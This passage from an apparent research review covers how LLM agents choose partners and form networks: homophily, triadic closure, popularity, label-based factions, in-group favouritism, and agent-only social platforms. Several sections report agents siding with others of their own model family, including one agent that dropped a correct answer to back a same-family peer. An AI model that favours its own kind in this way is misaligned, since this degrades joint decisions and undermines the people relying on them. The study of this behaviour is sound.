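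Papachristou and Yuan also measured how many of the new ties fell within the two groups. They treated a share above 50% as a sign of closure and community structure, and the models passed this test (P < 0.001). But passing does not show that segregation grew. About 83% of the starting network's ties are within groups, so new ties make it more segregated only if more than that share of them are within groups. Closing random wedges in this network would put 57% of new ties within groups, which would pass the test even though the network would become less segregated.

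In a 2024 preprint, Papachristou and Yuan also found that a larger share of new ties formed within groups than random choice would give. This is an even easier test to pass, because only 35% of the missing ties are within groups. New ties also formed between the groups, more often at higher temperatures, which make a model's answers more random.

Better evidence of closure comes from runs that started with a random network without groups, in which each pair had a 10% chance of a tie. The models' choices again produced more triangles than random choices did (P < 0.001). The models seem to favour friends of friends, at least when shared contacts are all they know about a candidate. Whether this divides a network depends on how strongly they favour the candidates with the most shared contacts, because a strong preference can keep new ties within groups.

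Each agent in the experiment saw every agent it was not yet tied to. The results therefore show whether a shared contact makes a candidate more attractive, but not whether agents would discover candidates through introductions.

### From friendships to a company

Papachristou and Yuan also tested how models weigh several cues at once, using real networks. Three were Facebook friendship networks at American universities, one recorded phone calls in Andorra, and one recorded calls and texts among a company's employees. The researchers removed one of a person's ties, then asked a model to choose between that contact and randomly selected strangers. The model chose from 15 candidates in the Facebook networks and five in the others.

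They then fitted a model in which the probability of choosing a candidate is proportional to

*d*^θ₁ × *w*^θ₂ × *c*^θ₃

where *d* is the candidate's number of contacts, *w* is its similarity to the person choosing, and *c* is the number of contacts the two share, all rescaled. If a cue's weight θ is 1, doubling the cue doubles the candidate's odds. If it is zero the cue has no effect, and if it is negative the cue counts against the candidate. The table gives some of the weights from the 2024 preprint.

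| Network | Model | Similarity | Shared contacts | Number of contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech friendships | GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.06 | 0.20 |
| Caltech friendships | GPT-4o Mini | 2.13 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Caltech friendships | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Caltech friendships | Llama 3 70B | 2.43 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Company | GPT-3.5 | −0.94 | −0.02 | 1.06 |
| Company | GPT-4o Mini | −0.85 | 0.87 | 1.38 |
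| Company | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −2.44 | 1.13 | 0.71 |
| Company | Llama 3 70B | −0.36 | 0.71 | 1.04 |

At Caltech, doubling a candidate's similarity multiplied its odds of being chosen by about 4.4 for GPT-4o Mini but only 1.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gave shared contacts the same weight as similarity. In the phone network, every model again favored similar candidates, while shared contacts slightly lowered a candidate's odds or made no clear difference.

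In the company network, agents running on every model were less likely to choose candidates similar to themselves, and popularity helped a candidate more than it did at Caltech. Each employee was either a manager or a subordinate, and the agents' stated reasons show subordinates seeking out managers to advance their careers. They were probably attracted to status rather than to difference. If managers also preferred managers, they would be choosing people similar to themselves.

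The evidence on triadic closure is less consistent. The preprint reports positive weights for shared contacts in the company network for most models, but the published version reports that the average effect of shared contacts was often negative in both the company and phone networks.

The preprint also shows that a network can lose triangles while its communities become more distinct. When GPT-4 replaced the lost ties at Caltech, the clustering coefficient was about 10% lower than in the original network, but modularity increased. Most of the candidates were random strangers, so many of the new ties probably joined people with few contacts in common.

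### A comparison with people

To compare the models with people, Papachristou and Yuan surveyed 100 American adults about a college friendship network and 103 about a company. Each participant chose one of three candidates after seeing each candidate's number of friends, friends in common and similarity. The researchers gave the same choices to five language models.

People and models both preferred similar candidates as friends and dissimilar ones at work. They also ranked the three cues in the same order of importance, but this is weak evidence that they choose alike, since two random rankings of three cues would match one time in six. The estimated probabilities of choosing each candidate are more informative. They usually differed by less than 0.10 between people and models.

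In the company survey, participants played an employee without managerial duties, and co-workers counted as "similar" candidates and managers as "dissimilar" ones. Preferring dissimilar candidates therefore meant preferring managers, which supports the status explanation.

The models were much more consistent than the people. If many agents ran on the same model, they might all choose the same kind of partner in cases where people's choices would vary.

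### Whether the preference survives an introduction

Triadic closure increases segregation only if agents still prefer similar partners strongly enough when they choose among friends of friends. The fitted weights cannot measure this, because the formula builds in biased closure by assuming that similarity has the same effect whether or not a candidate shares contacts with the agent.

Papachristou and Yuan repeated the tests with candidates from a recommendation system instead of random strangers. The system selected the most likely partners using shared contacts, similarity and popularity. In the Facebook networks, similarity usually remained the strongest influence on the models' choices, and its effect often grew. This suggests that an introduction through a shared contact would not remove the preference for similar partners. But the system had already favoured similar candidates, so the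 result doesn't isolate the effect of a shared contact.

### Sorting by politics, age and gender

In *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) collected more than a million choices from four fairly simple models. The prompt described the agent as a new member of a growing social network and gave it one attribute with two possible values, such as liberal or conservative. The agent then picked three members from a random list of up to 50, which showed each member's value and number of connections. Each network started with four members and grew to 350.

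The table shows the resulting assortativity, where 1 means complete sorting.

| Attribute | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o Mini | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political orientation | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Age | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Religious practice | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Ethnicity | 0.37 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Socio-economic status | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
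| Education | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Gender | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.01 |

An assortativity of 0.96 means that about 98% of ties are between agents of the same type, if there are two types of equal size. All four models sorted almost completely by politics, but their sorting by other attributes varied widely. GPT-4o Mini sorted strongly by gender, while Llama 4 Scout showed no overall gender sorting.

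The length of the list helps explain the extreme values. About 25 of the 50 candidates shared the newcomer's type, so an agent that consistently put type first could fill all three places with its own type, and would do so even if it gave type only slightly more weight than popularity. Near-complete sorting therefore shows that a model applied the preference consistently, but not necessarily that the preference was strong.

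Mehdizadeh and Hilbert concluded that shared beliefs divided the networks more than shared status did. The assortativity values support this for politics but not for beliefs in general. Averaged over the four models, assortativity was 0.75 for religious practice and 0.83 for age, and the difference was not significant.

The choices were also lopsided. On average, about 45% of ties went from a female newcomer to a female member, but only 25% went from a male newcomer to a male member. If half the newcomers were women and half were men, women chose women about 90% of the time, while men chose men and women equally often. In six of these networks, female members averaged 7.4 connections and male members 4.5. Newcomers without a degree chose graduates more often than the reverse, and those who did not practise a religion chose those who did.

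One-sided attraction of this kind can look like a preference for unlike members. The researchers excluded an eighth attribute, whether a member's interests were "active" or "passive", because the models treated it inconsistently. Its assortativity ranged from 0.28 for Gemini to −0.32 for Claude 3 Haiku. If everyone chose active members, half of the ties would join unlike members, and three quarters of all tie-ends would belong to active members. Assortativity would then be (0.50 − 0.625)/(1 − 0.625), or −0.33, even if no one preferred unlike members. Claude's value is almost the same, but a partial preference for unlike members could also produce it.

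The experiment has several other limits. Each agent had only one visible attribute and no memory. When a model repeatedly gave a member name that was not on the list, the researchers substituted the closest match. They also didn't control for models preferring some random names to others, though such a preference could hardly explain the sorting by politics.

All the types were human social categories that the researchers wrote into the prompt. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that research on homophily among language models often assigns gender in this way. A model can learn from human writing that liberals befriend liberals, so choosing partners by such categories is weak evidence of whether it would prefer agents from its own model family.

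### Choosing a partner for a task

Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Not Birds of a Feather*, found the opposite pattern when agents chose someone to work with. A host agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 received a task and picked one of six candidates. Five each had one pronounced personality trait: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness or neuroticism. The sixth was balanced. The researchers told the host in the prompt that all the candidates had the same model, tools, knowledge, speed and cost, and differed only in personality and working style.

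The researchers first ran 150 trials in which the host had no assigned personality. It chose the conscientious candidate 103 times, the open one 33 times and the neurotic one 14 times, and it never chose the other three. The task largely determined the choice. The open candidate won every creative task, and the conscientious one won at least 90% of the trials in planning, problem solving and combining information. In analytical tasks, the neurotic candidate won 37% of the time, usually because the host expected it to notice risks and errors.

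In another 225 trials, the host had one of the five pronounced personalities, so one candidate always matched it. The host chose that candidate 25 times, or 11.1%, compared with 16.7% for random choice among six (p = 0.025).

Wang and colleagues' data count against their suggestion that the hosts' focus on the task might have been enough to push this figure below chance. Each of the five personalities hosted equally often and faced the same tasks. If hosts had ignored their own personality and chosen as the neutral hosts did, the expected number of matches would have been 45 × (0.687 + 0.220 + 0.093) = 45, or 20% of the trials. The hosts picked their own personality only a little over half as often as that.

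| Host's personality | Expected matches from neutral choices | Actual matches |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientious | 31 | 13 |
| Open | 10 | 11 |
| Neurotic | 4 | 1 |
| Extraverted | 0 | 0 |
| Agreeable | 0 | 0 |

The case for complementarity comes mainly from conscientious hosts, who account for most of the gap. They often chose a neurotic or open partner instead of another conscientious one, typically reasoning that the partner would add vigilance or ideas to their own ability to carry out a plan. Open hosts showed no such shift. Extraverted and agreeable hosts could hardly have shown one, since neutral hosts never picked extraverted or agreeable partners.

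The researchers also found that hosts chose partners whose personalities were farther from their own than random choice would produce (an average distance of 2.51, compared with 2.22). This adds little independent evidence, because the average mostly reflects how seldom hosts chose a match. A matching candidate was at distance 0, the balanced one at 2, and all the others at 2.83, and hosts almost never chose the balanced one.

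The wording of the profiles may also have affected the result. Each profile paired a strength with a drawback, and the agreeable candidate's drawback was a reluctance to disagree even when disagreement might help. A host looking for a useful colleague could reject that candidate for that drawback alone. Wang and colleagues tested only one model and one set of descriptions, and did not check whether the chosen partners performed better.

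Every candidate supposedly ran on the same model, so the study did not test preferences between model families. It does show that language models do not always prefer similar partners. When a description suggests what a candidate might be good at, a model may choose on that basis instead, even if it is told that all the candidates are equally capable.

### Popular agents

Agents can also choose partners because many others have already chosen them. Network researchers call this preferential attachment. In the standard model, a newcomer's chance of linking to a member is proportional to that member's number of ties, so early leads grow and a few members become hubs.

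Language models can favour popular candidates even more strongly. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert grew networks of 1,500 members in which newcomers saw only how many connections each candidate had. The newcomers' choices resembled always picking the most connected candidates on the list. Papachristou and Yuan found that models preferred well-connected members in networks of 200, even when the prompt listed each member's contacts without counting them. When the prompt gave only the counts, nearly all ties went to a few members, producing star-like networks.

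Agents again favoured popular members most strongly when popularity was the only cue. Visible attributes reduced its influence in Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's experiment, but newcomers with few ties still tended to link to members with many. When politics was visible, 97–99% of ties were between agents of the same political type, so the network must have split into political groups that each had their own popular members.

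The same networks also show that sorting doesn't always produce more triangles. GPT-4o Mini's networks had a clustering coefficient of 0.47 when the model could see only the numbers of connections and 0.22 when it could also see politics. Hubs that link to each other create many triangles, as the superhubs did in the simulations by Bianconi and colleagues.

### Networks that form during work

In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) studied agents that had a practical reason to communicate, because they were answering questions from partial evidence or debating possible answers. Each network began with four agents, two of each type, and developed over 100 steps. The types could be different models or different roles.

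At each step, a central program introduced pairs of agents. One agent wrote a message to persuade the other to connect, and the recipient decided how much communication to accept, measured in text length, rounds of discussion and reasoning effort. For each type of agent, the researchers divided the communication it sent by the communication it received. A ratio above 1 meant the type influenced others more than they influenced it.

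Zhang and Krishnamurthy found that stronger models usually had more influence than weaker ones, though the size of the advantage varied with the task. They compared GPT-4.1 with GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and a large Llama model with a small one.

An agent's assigned role could outweigh the advantage of running on a more capable model. When every agent ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, explainers generally had more influence than verifiers, and proponents had more than opponents. This pattern usually persisted when the explainers and proponents ran on the weaker Gemini model. The researchers call this a glass-ceiling effect because the more capable agents stayed in less influential positions.

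The experiment is weaker evidence that the agents themselves prefer popular partners. The agents decided how much to communicate, but the program was more likely to introduce agents of a type that already had more communication. It then picked an agent at random within that type. Because these rules favoured types rather than individuals, they would tend to produce a dominant type more than a few highly connected agents.

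Zhang and Krishnamurthy fitted equations to the agents' choices and used them to predict each type's share of communication. The normalised mean squared error was about 10% for the GPT-4.1 pair and 13% for the Gemini pair. Zhang and Krishnamurthy also proved that the shares converge to a single stable outcome. The proof assumes that only one such outcome exists, so it does not rule out the dependence on history that Asikainen and colleagues found in their model.

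The influence ratio shows that the two types had not separated completely. If they had stopped communicating with each other, each type would receive exactly as much as it sent, and both ratios would be 1. For example, if explainers send 60% of all communication and receive 40%, their ratio is 1.5, and at least 20% of all communication must go from explainers to verifiers. The ratio does not measure how much each type communicates internally.

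This structure resembles a core and a periphery more than two closed camps. More contact between types does not always help in such a network. When the researchers reduced communication from explainers to verifiers, the share of truthful answers rose modestly in a network dominated by the less reliable agents but fell where the dominant agents were more reliable.

### Conditions for similarity and complementarity

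Agents chose friends and colleagues differently, but the setting alone does not explain the difference. In the test with hobbies and colours, agents preferred similar partners even when the setting was a workplace. They preferred dissimilar partners in the company network, where the visible difference was rank, and in the experiment with tasks, where the profiles described working styles. Rank and working style both gave agents a reason to expect more from some candidates than from others.

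A plausible reading is that these models choose similar partners when a type has social meaning or when they have no better information, and choose by usefulness when a type suggests that a candidate would be useful. Choosing by usefulness may lead them to pick partners who complement them or to all pick the same type. The experiments do not establish this, because they also differed in models, attributes and number of candidates. A direct test would ask one model to choose a friend and then a colleague from the same profiles.

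Agents can also become segregated by choosing the most useful partners. The travel company's agent favoured its own model family because those agents' answers came in the form it expected. If agents from the same family are easier to work with, an agent that chooses partners only for their usefulness to the task will still sort by family. None of these studies labelled candidates by model family and tested whether agents preferred their own, so they cannot show how common this would be.

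The effect of triadic closure also depends on the kind of preference. Closure increases segregation if agents accept introduced candidates of their own type more than twice as readily as candidates of other types. In the political networks, same-type ties outnumbered cross-type ties by more than 30 to one. If even a small part of that preference carried over to introductions, it could exceed the threshold.

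The reverse would happen to agents that seek complements. If two groups are equal in size and agents accept the other type three times as readily as their own, most of an agent's contacts are of the other type, and most of their contacts are of the agent's own type. Without closure, integration is 0.75. If half of all candidates come through introductions, the model of Asikainen and colleagues gives 0.71 when agents apply the same preference to introduced candidates, and 0.61 when they ignore the type of those candidates. Introductions would therefore bring these agents more partners of their own type, although the network would remain more mixed than expected by chance.

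## Visible labels as a source of factions

The experiments on partner choice did not tell agents which model family each candidate came from. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* tested groups of 9 to 25 agents that could see each other's model-family labels and had to reach a joint decision. Xavier Del Giudice and colleagues found that these groups split into factions, meaning groups of agents whose contacts and agreement follow a shared label. The factions formed around the visible label even when it was false.

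### Two games with a shared goal

The agents ran on models from up to five open-weight families (Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM), whose parameters anyone can download. In the leader-election game, each agent votes for one agent per round, possibly itself, and the game ends when one agent gets at least three quarters of the votes. In the exclusion game, agents vote to remove one another, and each removal requires about two thirds of the votes. The group wins once the number of remaining agents is no larger than the starting size of its smallest family.

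Most games had a limit of 20 rounds. The whole group succeeded or failed together, and no agent earned anything by supporting its own family. After voting, each agent sent its vote and a short message to two agents of its choice, who read them in the next round.

The researchers ran each configuration 50 times and varied only the labels. In some groups, agents saw no labels. In others, each agent saw its own family name and everyone else's. In a third version, they shuffled the family names so that every agent had a false one. They then repeated the true and shuffled versions with colours, such as teal and coral, in place of the names.

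### Comparing communities with labels

Del Giudice and colleagues looked for factions by building an agreement graph from each run. If agent A writes to agent B in four rounds, and B's next vote matches the vote A sent in three of them, the tie from A to B has a weight of 3/4. They measured homophily by dividing the average weight for pairs with the same label by the average for pairs with different labels, counting pairs that never made contact as zero.

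For the search for communities they used the number of matches, three in this example, and added the two directions together. A standard algorithm then looked for the division with the highest modularity. To see whether the communities it found matched the labels, the researchers used a score called adjusted mutual information. Mutual information measures how much an agent's community reveals about its label, and the adjustment removes what chance would produce:

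(observed − expected by chance) / (maximum − expected by chance)

A score of 1 means that communities and labels coincide, and a score near 0 means they are unrelated. Scores in between are harder to interpret. Suppose 12 agents belong to four families of three, and the families pair up into two alliances. Every family has stayed together, but each community contains two families, so a common version of the score is only about 0.60.

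Del Giudice and colleagues called a group factional only if both the homophily ratio and this score were significantly above chance.

### Factions that follow a false label

The table gives the range of scores across group sizes. Its last column comes from a replication on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. In the replication, the agents discussed a question while electing a leader, whose answer became the group's answer.

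| Labels shown, and what the communities are compared with | Leader election | Exclusion | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; true families | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 | 0.00–0.05 |
| True family names; the same names | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 | 0.28–0.40 |
| Shuffled names; the names shown | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 | 0.17–0.31 |
| Shuffled names; true families | 0.04–0.18 | 0.03–0.29 | 0.07–0.17 |

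In the two games, all 24 experiments with true or shuffled family names produced factions, and none of the 12 without labels did. Groups with families of equal size split as clearly as groups where one family outnumbered the others. The highest scores in the last row for each game come from groups of nine with families of four, three and two. In these groups, giving every agent a false name forces all members of one family to share a label, so the true and visible families overlap.

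Labels affected the agents' choices even when they carried no reputation. Shuffled colours produced scores of 0.72 to 0.95 in the exclusion game, higher than shuffled family names did, but had a somewhat weaker effect than names in the leader elections.

Agents might also have recognised their own family by its writing style. The researchers tested this by measuring how well each agent's model predicted the other agents' messages. Models predicted messages from their own true family slightly better, whatever the labels, but the factions did not follow this difference. The probability that an agent's model gave to another agent's vote followed the visible label instead. The models also could not reliably identify their own family. They named it correctly in 35% of answers when they had no label, and they repeated a false label in 78% of answers when given one.

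### The cost to the group

Labels made the groups slower and less successful. The table compares groups of 12 with no labels and with true family names.

| Task | Success | Rounds | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader election | 99% → 86% | 7.2 → 10.5 | 114,000 → 208,000 |
| Exclusion | 83% → 50% | 17.3 → 18.8 | 219,000 → 295,000 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 72% → 64% | 12.6 → 14.5 | 395,000 → 430,000 |

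Averaged over the two games, true labels increased the number of rounds by 30% and tokens by 55%, and lowered the success rate from 96% to 81%. Exclusion with 25 agents rarely succeeded in any condition. Eight of 100 groups without labels succeeded, and none with labels did.

One GPQA-Diamond run shows how a label can lead to a wrong answer. A Qwen agent had the correct answer but backed another Qwen agent, which had a different one, reasoning that Qwen models are usually reliable. In the next round it heard the same wrong answer from two Qwen agents and adopted it. Seven of the nine agents eventually elected the agent it had backed, and the group submitted the wrong answer.

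Even so, the factions were not closed. A leader in a group of 12 needed nine votes, which had to come from at least three of the four families. With true labels, 86% of the groups still elected a leader within 20 rounds.

The games do not test triadic closure. Every agent saw the full list of active agents in each round and could write to any of them, so none needed an introduction to reach another. Testing closure would require a version in which an agent could write only to its current contacts and to agents those contacts had named.

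The agreement graph also combines two premises of the argument for fragmentation, because a strong tie requires that one agent chose to write to another and that the recipient then voted the same way. With true labels, same-family pairs had 1.7 to 2.5 times the average weight of other pairs in leader elections and 3.0 to 4.7 times in exclusion. These figures are not comparable with the break-even ratio of two to one, above which closure always increases segregation, because that ratio concerns how readily agents accept introduced candidates, while these figures include agreement after contact and involve no introductions.

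### When generosity has a price

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, separated the effect of a label from the effect of what agents had seen each other do. The study covered fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models in about 4,400 small societies. A typical society had eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and a log recorded who had given what to whom. Each agent then made a series of separate decisions, some with the log and some without, and with labels either visible or hidden.

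Favouritism was the number of points an agent gave to the candidate from its own group minus the number it gave to the other candidate. In one version of the task, the agent had to give away all ten points. In the other, it could keep some, so giving more left it with fewer. The table shows how much favouritism a label added when agents had no history, and how much the history then added in the version where agents could keep points.

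| Model | Label alone, costless | Label alone, with a price | Added by history, with a price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

When agents could not keep points, 12 of the 15 OpenAI models showed a label effect of more than three points. The median effect among those 12 fell from about six points to about two once agents could keep points. History then influenced 13 of the 15 models more than labels did, and it also affected newcomers who had a group's label but no record of their own.

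Favouritism falls without a history partly because agents give away fewer points. An agent that keeps 8.7 of its ten points has only 1.3 left to give, so it can't favour its group by more than 1.3. Most models kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points without a history and 2.8 or fewer with one. The effect of history therefore reflects greater generosity as well as stronger favouritism, and comparing shares of the points given would separate the two.

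The wording of the prompt also affects the results. When Chen deleted only the sentence telling agents that they would receive nothing either way, the share of decisions that gave one candidate all ten points fell from over half to a quarter. A plainer description of the task removed the history effect in GPT-4.1 mini, but in nine stronger models the effect stayed above two points under all four wordings.

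### Copying what the group does

Chen's best evidence on the mechanism comes from tests that replaced the real history with a scripted one. In one script, each group favoured itself. In another, the agent's own group favoured the other group. A third kept the first pattern but made the candidate from the agent's group stingy towards the agent and the candidate from the other group generous. The tests used the version with a price and hid the labels when the agent decided, though the history still recorded each agent's group.

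| Model | Groups favour themselves | Own group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

All 18 models favoured the other group after seeing their own group do so. When the history showed everyone dividing points evenly, favouritism ranged from 0 to 1.6 points. Fixed loyalty to their own label would not produce this pattern. Chen concludes that agents conform to the behaviour they have seen in their group and use the label to extend it to strangers.

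An individual's record could override this preference for the in-group. Eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider than to the stingy insider, while the four smallest still favoured the insider. Showing the labels again moved some mid-sized models back towards favouring their own group. GPT-4.1, for example, went from favouring the outsider by 1.6 points to favouring the insider by 0.5.

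GPT-6 Astra shows why a model's behaviour in one population may not carry over to another. In the live societies, it divided the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. Because every agent began by dividing evenly, none saw a group favour itself. Yet Astra showed strong favouritism when the scripted history contained it. The behaviour of others mattered far more than its own. Astra favoured its group by 5.0 points after seeing only the others' part of the history, but by 0.2 after seeing only its own part. Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved similarly. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group but mostly did not copy favouritism towards its own.

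Favouritism based on labels also continued after agents changed groups. When Chen offered agents a free move to another group, those on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models accepted at most 10% of the offers. In scripted scenarios where they had moved, agents on 14 models favoured strangers with their new group's label over strangers with their old one. Their treatment of former partners varied, and agents on some stronger models kept rewarding partners who had treated them well.

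### Why one study finds strong factions

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Chen's weak effect was for a label without any history, whereas agents in the coordination games saw labels throughout a run and could copy each other's use of them. When Chen's agents had both a label and a history, many showed strong favouritism too. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the effects of the label and the history add up to the full ten points.

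The tasks also gave agents different reasons to use a label. The points task required no coordination, but a group that must agree on one name out of twelve needs some way to narrow the choice, and without labels the names were only numbers. In the first round of one exclusion game, before it had any history to copy, an agent reasoned that it did not yet know the others' strategies and so could try to coordinate with agents that shared its label. Labels can help each faction coordinate and still slow down the whole group, because the factions settle on different candidates.

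Another difference is that agents in the games gave up nothing by supporting an agent with the same label, which makes the games closer to Chen's costless task. *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents* (Lee, 2026) partly tests the effect of cost. Twenty agents met at random over 500 turns and chose how to treat each other, for example by cooperating or criticising. With visible labels, agents on all six models came to trust their own group more, while with hidden labels the difference was near zero. Lee then limited each agent to two cooperative acts in every ten turns. The bias did not grow significantly on any model, and its average was lower on all six. But the limit also left fewer chances to build trust, and agents could not keep anything for themselves, so this is weaker evidence about cost than Chen's comparison.

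Lee's results also show that bias does not always produce a divided network. When Lee linked agents with high mutual trust, same-label ties were more common than expected by chance for only two of the six models, with assortativity of about 0.08 and 0.09.

The label effect doesn't consistently shrink as models get stronger. The games used fairly small open-weight models, and the most even-handed models in Chen's study were recent ones from leading developers, which would fit such a pattern. But in the costless task, the label effect was 1.6 points for GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model, and more than nine for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Stronger models also tended to respond more to history.

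Reasoning does not reliably prevent factions either. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, twelve open-weight models were less likely to follow a wrong majority if it came from the other group, even when the groups were only colours. They followed it 4.2% of the time, compared with 13.3% for an unlabelled majority. When the models reasoned step by step, most of these differences shrank and were no longer significant. But the agents in the coordination games often reasoned at great length and still formed factions.

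An even split in an allocation task may also reflect training on how to answer such requests. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120B, a larger version of one of the models in the games, refused 10% to 24% of requests to divide resources between arbitrary groups when it had no assigned personality. A model could decline to favour a group in such a test and still use labels when choosing allies.

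Researchers could separate these causes by giving the same models both tasks. If model strength explains the difference, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 should elect leaders without forming factions, and the open-weight models should show a large label effect even when they can keep points. If the need to coordinate explains it, the stronger models should form factions too, and a neutral rule for choosing candidates should weaken the factions. Researchers could also test whether agents still favor their own label when they lose points for supporting a less suitable candidate who shares it. Comparing first-round choices with later ones would show how much of the effect comes from copying.

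Mixed populations need their own test, because an agent like Astra might start to favour its group if agents on other models did so first. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) studies a related question in a mathematical model with 100 agents and two arbitrary labels. Biased agents overestimate the agreement in messages from their own group and underestimate it in messages from the other. The outcome depends on how strong the bias is and what share of agents have it. The population can also split into two camps unrelated to the labels, even when no agent is biased. Testing agents one at a time would therefore not be enough to predict whether a mixed population would divide by label.

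### Hiding labels and keeping records

Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding model families from the agents. Each agent would see only what it needs to know about the others' abilities, while an orchestrator, the program that assigns work and passes messages, would keep the provider's identity for routing and audits. Their results support this, since groups without labels formed no factions and worked faster. Similarly, *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) found that in debates between language models, removing the markers that told an agent which answer was its own reduced its bias towards either its own answer or another agent's.

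Hiding labels works best from the start. Chen's agents still favoured their group after the labels had disappeared because they remembered which named agents belonged to it. When the candidates also had new names, favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. But new names also erase individual records, and those records led the stronger models to choose a generous outsider over a stingy insider. Permanent names without group labels avoid this trade-off, and the unlabelled coordination games already used them.

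This remedy would not prevent groups from forming through shared contacts. Descriptions of ability could also become labels, much as personality profiles influenced the choice of partners for a task.

How much hiding labels weakens accountability depends on who keeps the hidden information. Lee found that the bias appeared in the agents' logs only in who received friendly treatment, not as more criticism or gossip, so an auditor would need to know each agent's group to detect it. Knowing agents' identities also helps in judging whether those that agree are likely to share the same errors. An agent that cannot see model families has to rely on the orchestrator to check this.

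Inside one company, the orchestrator can keep such records. On an open network, agents from different firms may not share an orchestrator, and a firm whose agent receives harmful advice needs to know which provider to hold responsible. The travel company could remove the provider's name from an agent card before its agent reads it, and keep the original for disputes. Its agent would then choose without the label, but the company would have to trust that the card was accurate.

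Trust based on labels needs outside verification. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, models followed a wrong majority about six percentage points more often when it was described as "safety-aligned", although nothing supported the description. The paper recommends authenticated communication between agents, and asking each agent for its own answer before it sees anyone else's. The second measure prevents labels from affecting an agent's first judgement, even if the agent later learns who its partners are.

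## What the networks on AI-only social platforms look like

The experiments so far gave small groups of agents a fixed task or a fixed choice. On two social platforms, Chirper.ai and Moltbook, tens of thousands of agents have formed ties over weeks or months. These platforms show what large networks of agents look like, but researchers could only observe them, not control whom an agent met.

### Who runs the agents and what counts as a tie

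Chirper.ai opened in April 2023 and resembles X. A person writes a short description of an agent, and the platform runs the agent. Li, Yang and Zhao (2023) counted more than 45,000 accounts within a few months of the opening in *Are you in a Masquerade?*. A language model decided what each account posted, liked and followed, and the account's creator could only watch. Researchers usually treat a follow as the tie between two accounts.

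Moltbook opened in January 2026 and resembles Reddit. Agents post in topic forums called submolts, comment on posts and vote. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agents join and take part. Many run on their owners' computers using OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. The owner installs Moltbook's instructions, and every 30 minutes the agent downloads a checklist from the platform and carries it out. It reads the feed and may comment or post.

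Owners also shape their agents through prompts and goals, which is why *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) calls the platform a hybrid of humans and AI. People may also have operated some accounts themselves. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that, in its first days, Moltbook had weak or no checks on whether a person or an agent was operating an account.

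On Moltbook, a tie is usually a comment, a single action that may never lead to another. This makes a large difference to the share of ties that are mutual. Price and colleagues found that about 1% of comment ties on Moltbook were mutual. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) found that 42.8% of follows on Chirper.ai were mutual, which is similar to human networks.

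### Similarity between linked agents on Chirper.ai

Hashemi and Macy studied 32,000 agents and 7 million English posts from April 2023 to May 2024. They converted each agent's posts into a list of numbers representing their content, and compared agents by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. On average, agents were 1.22 times as similar to members of their own network community as to agents outside it. Agents were 1.91 times as similar to the accounts they followed as to the accounts they did not follow.

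The second figure is a ratio of average similarities, so it does not show how much similarity raised the odds of a follow, although Hashemi and Macy describe it as how much more likely agents were to follow similar accounts. They compared agents at the time of following to rule out later influence, but their formula appears to average all of each agent's posts, so posts written after the follow may have raised the figure.

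They also found that linked agents grew more alike the longer they had been linked. Their average cosine similarity rose about sixfold in a year, and since cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, newly linked agents must have averaged at most 0.17. Similarity also rose among 4,805 agents whose creators had given them no backstory.

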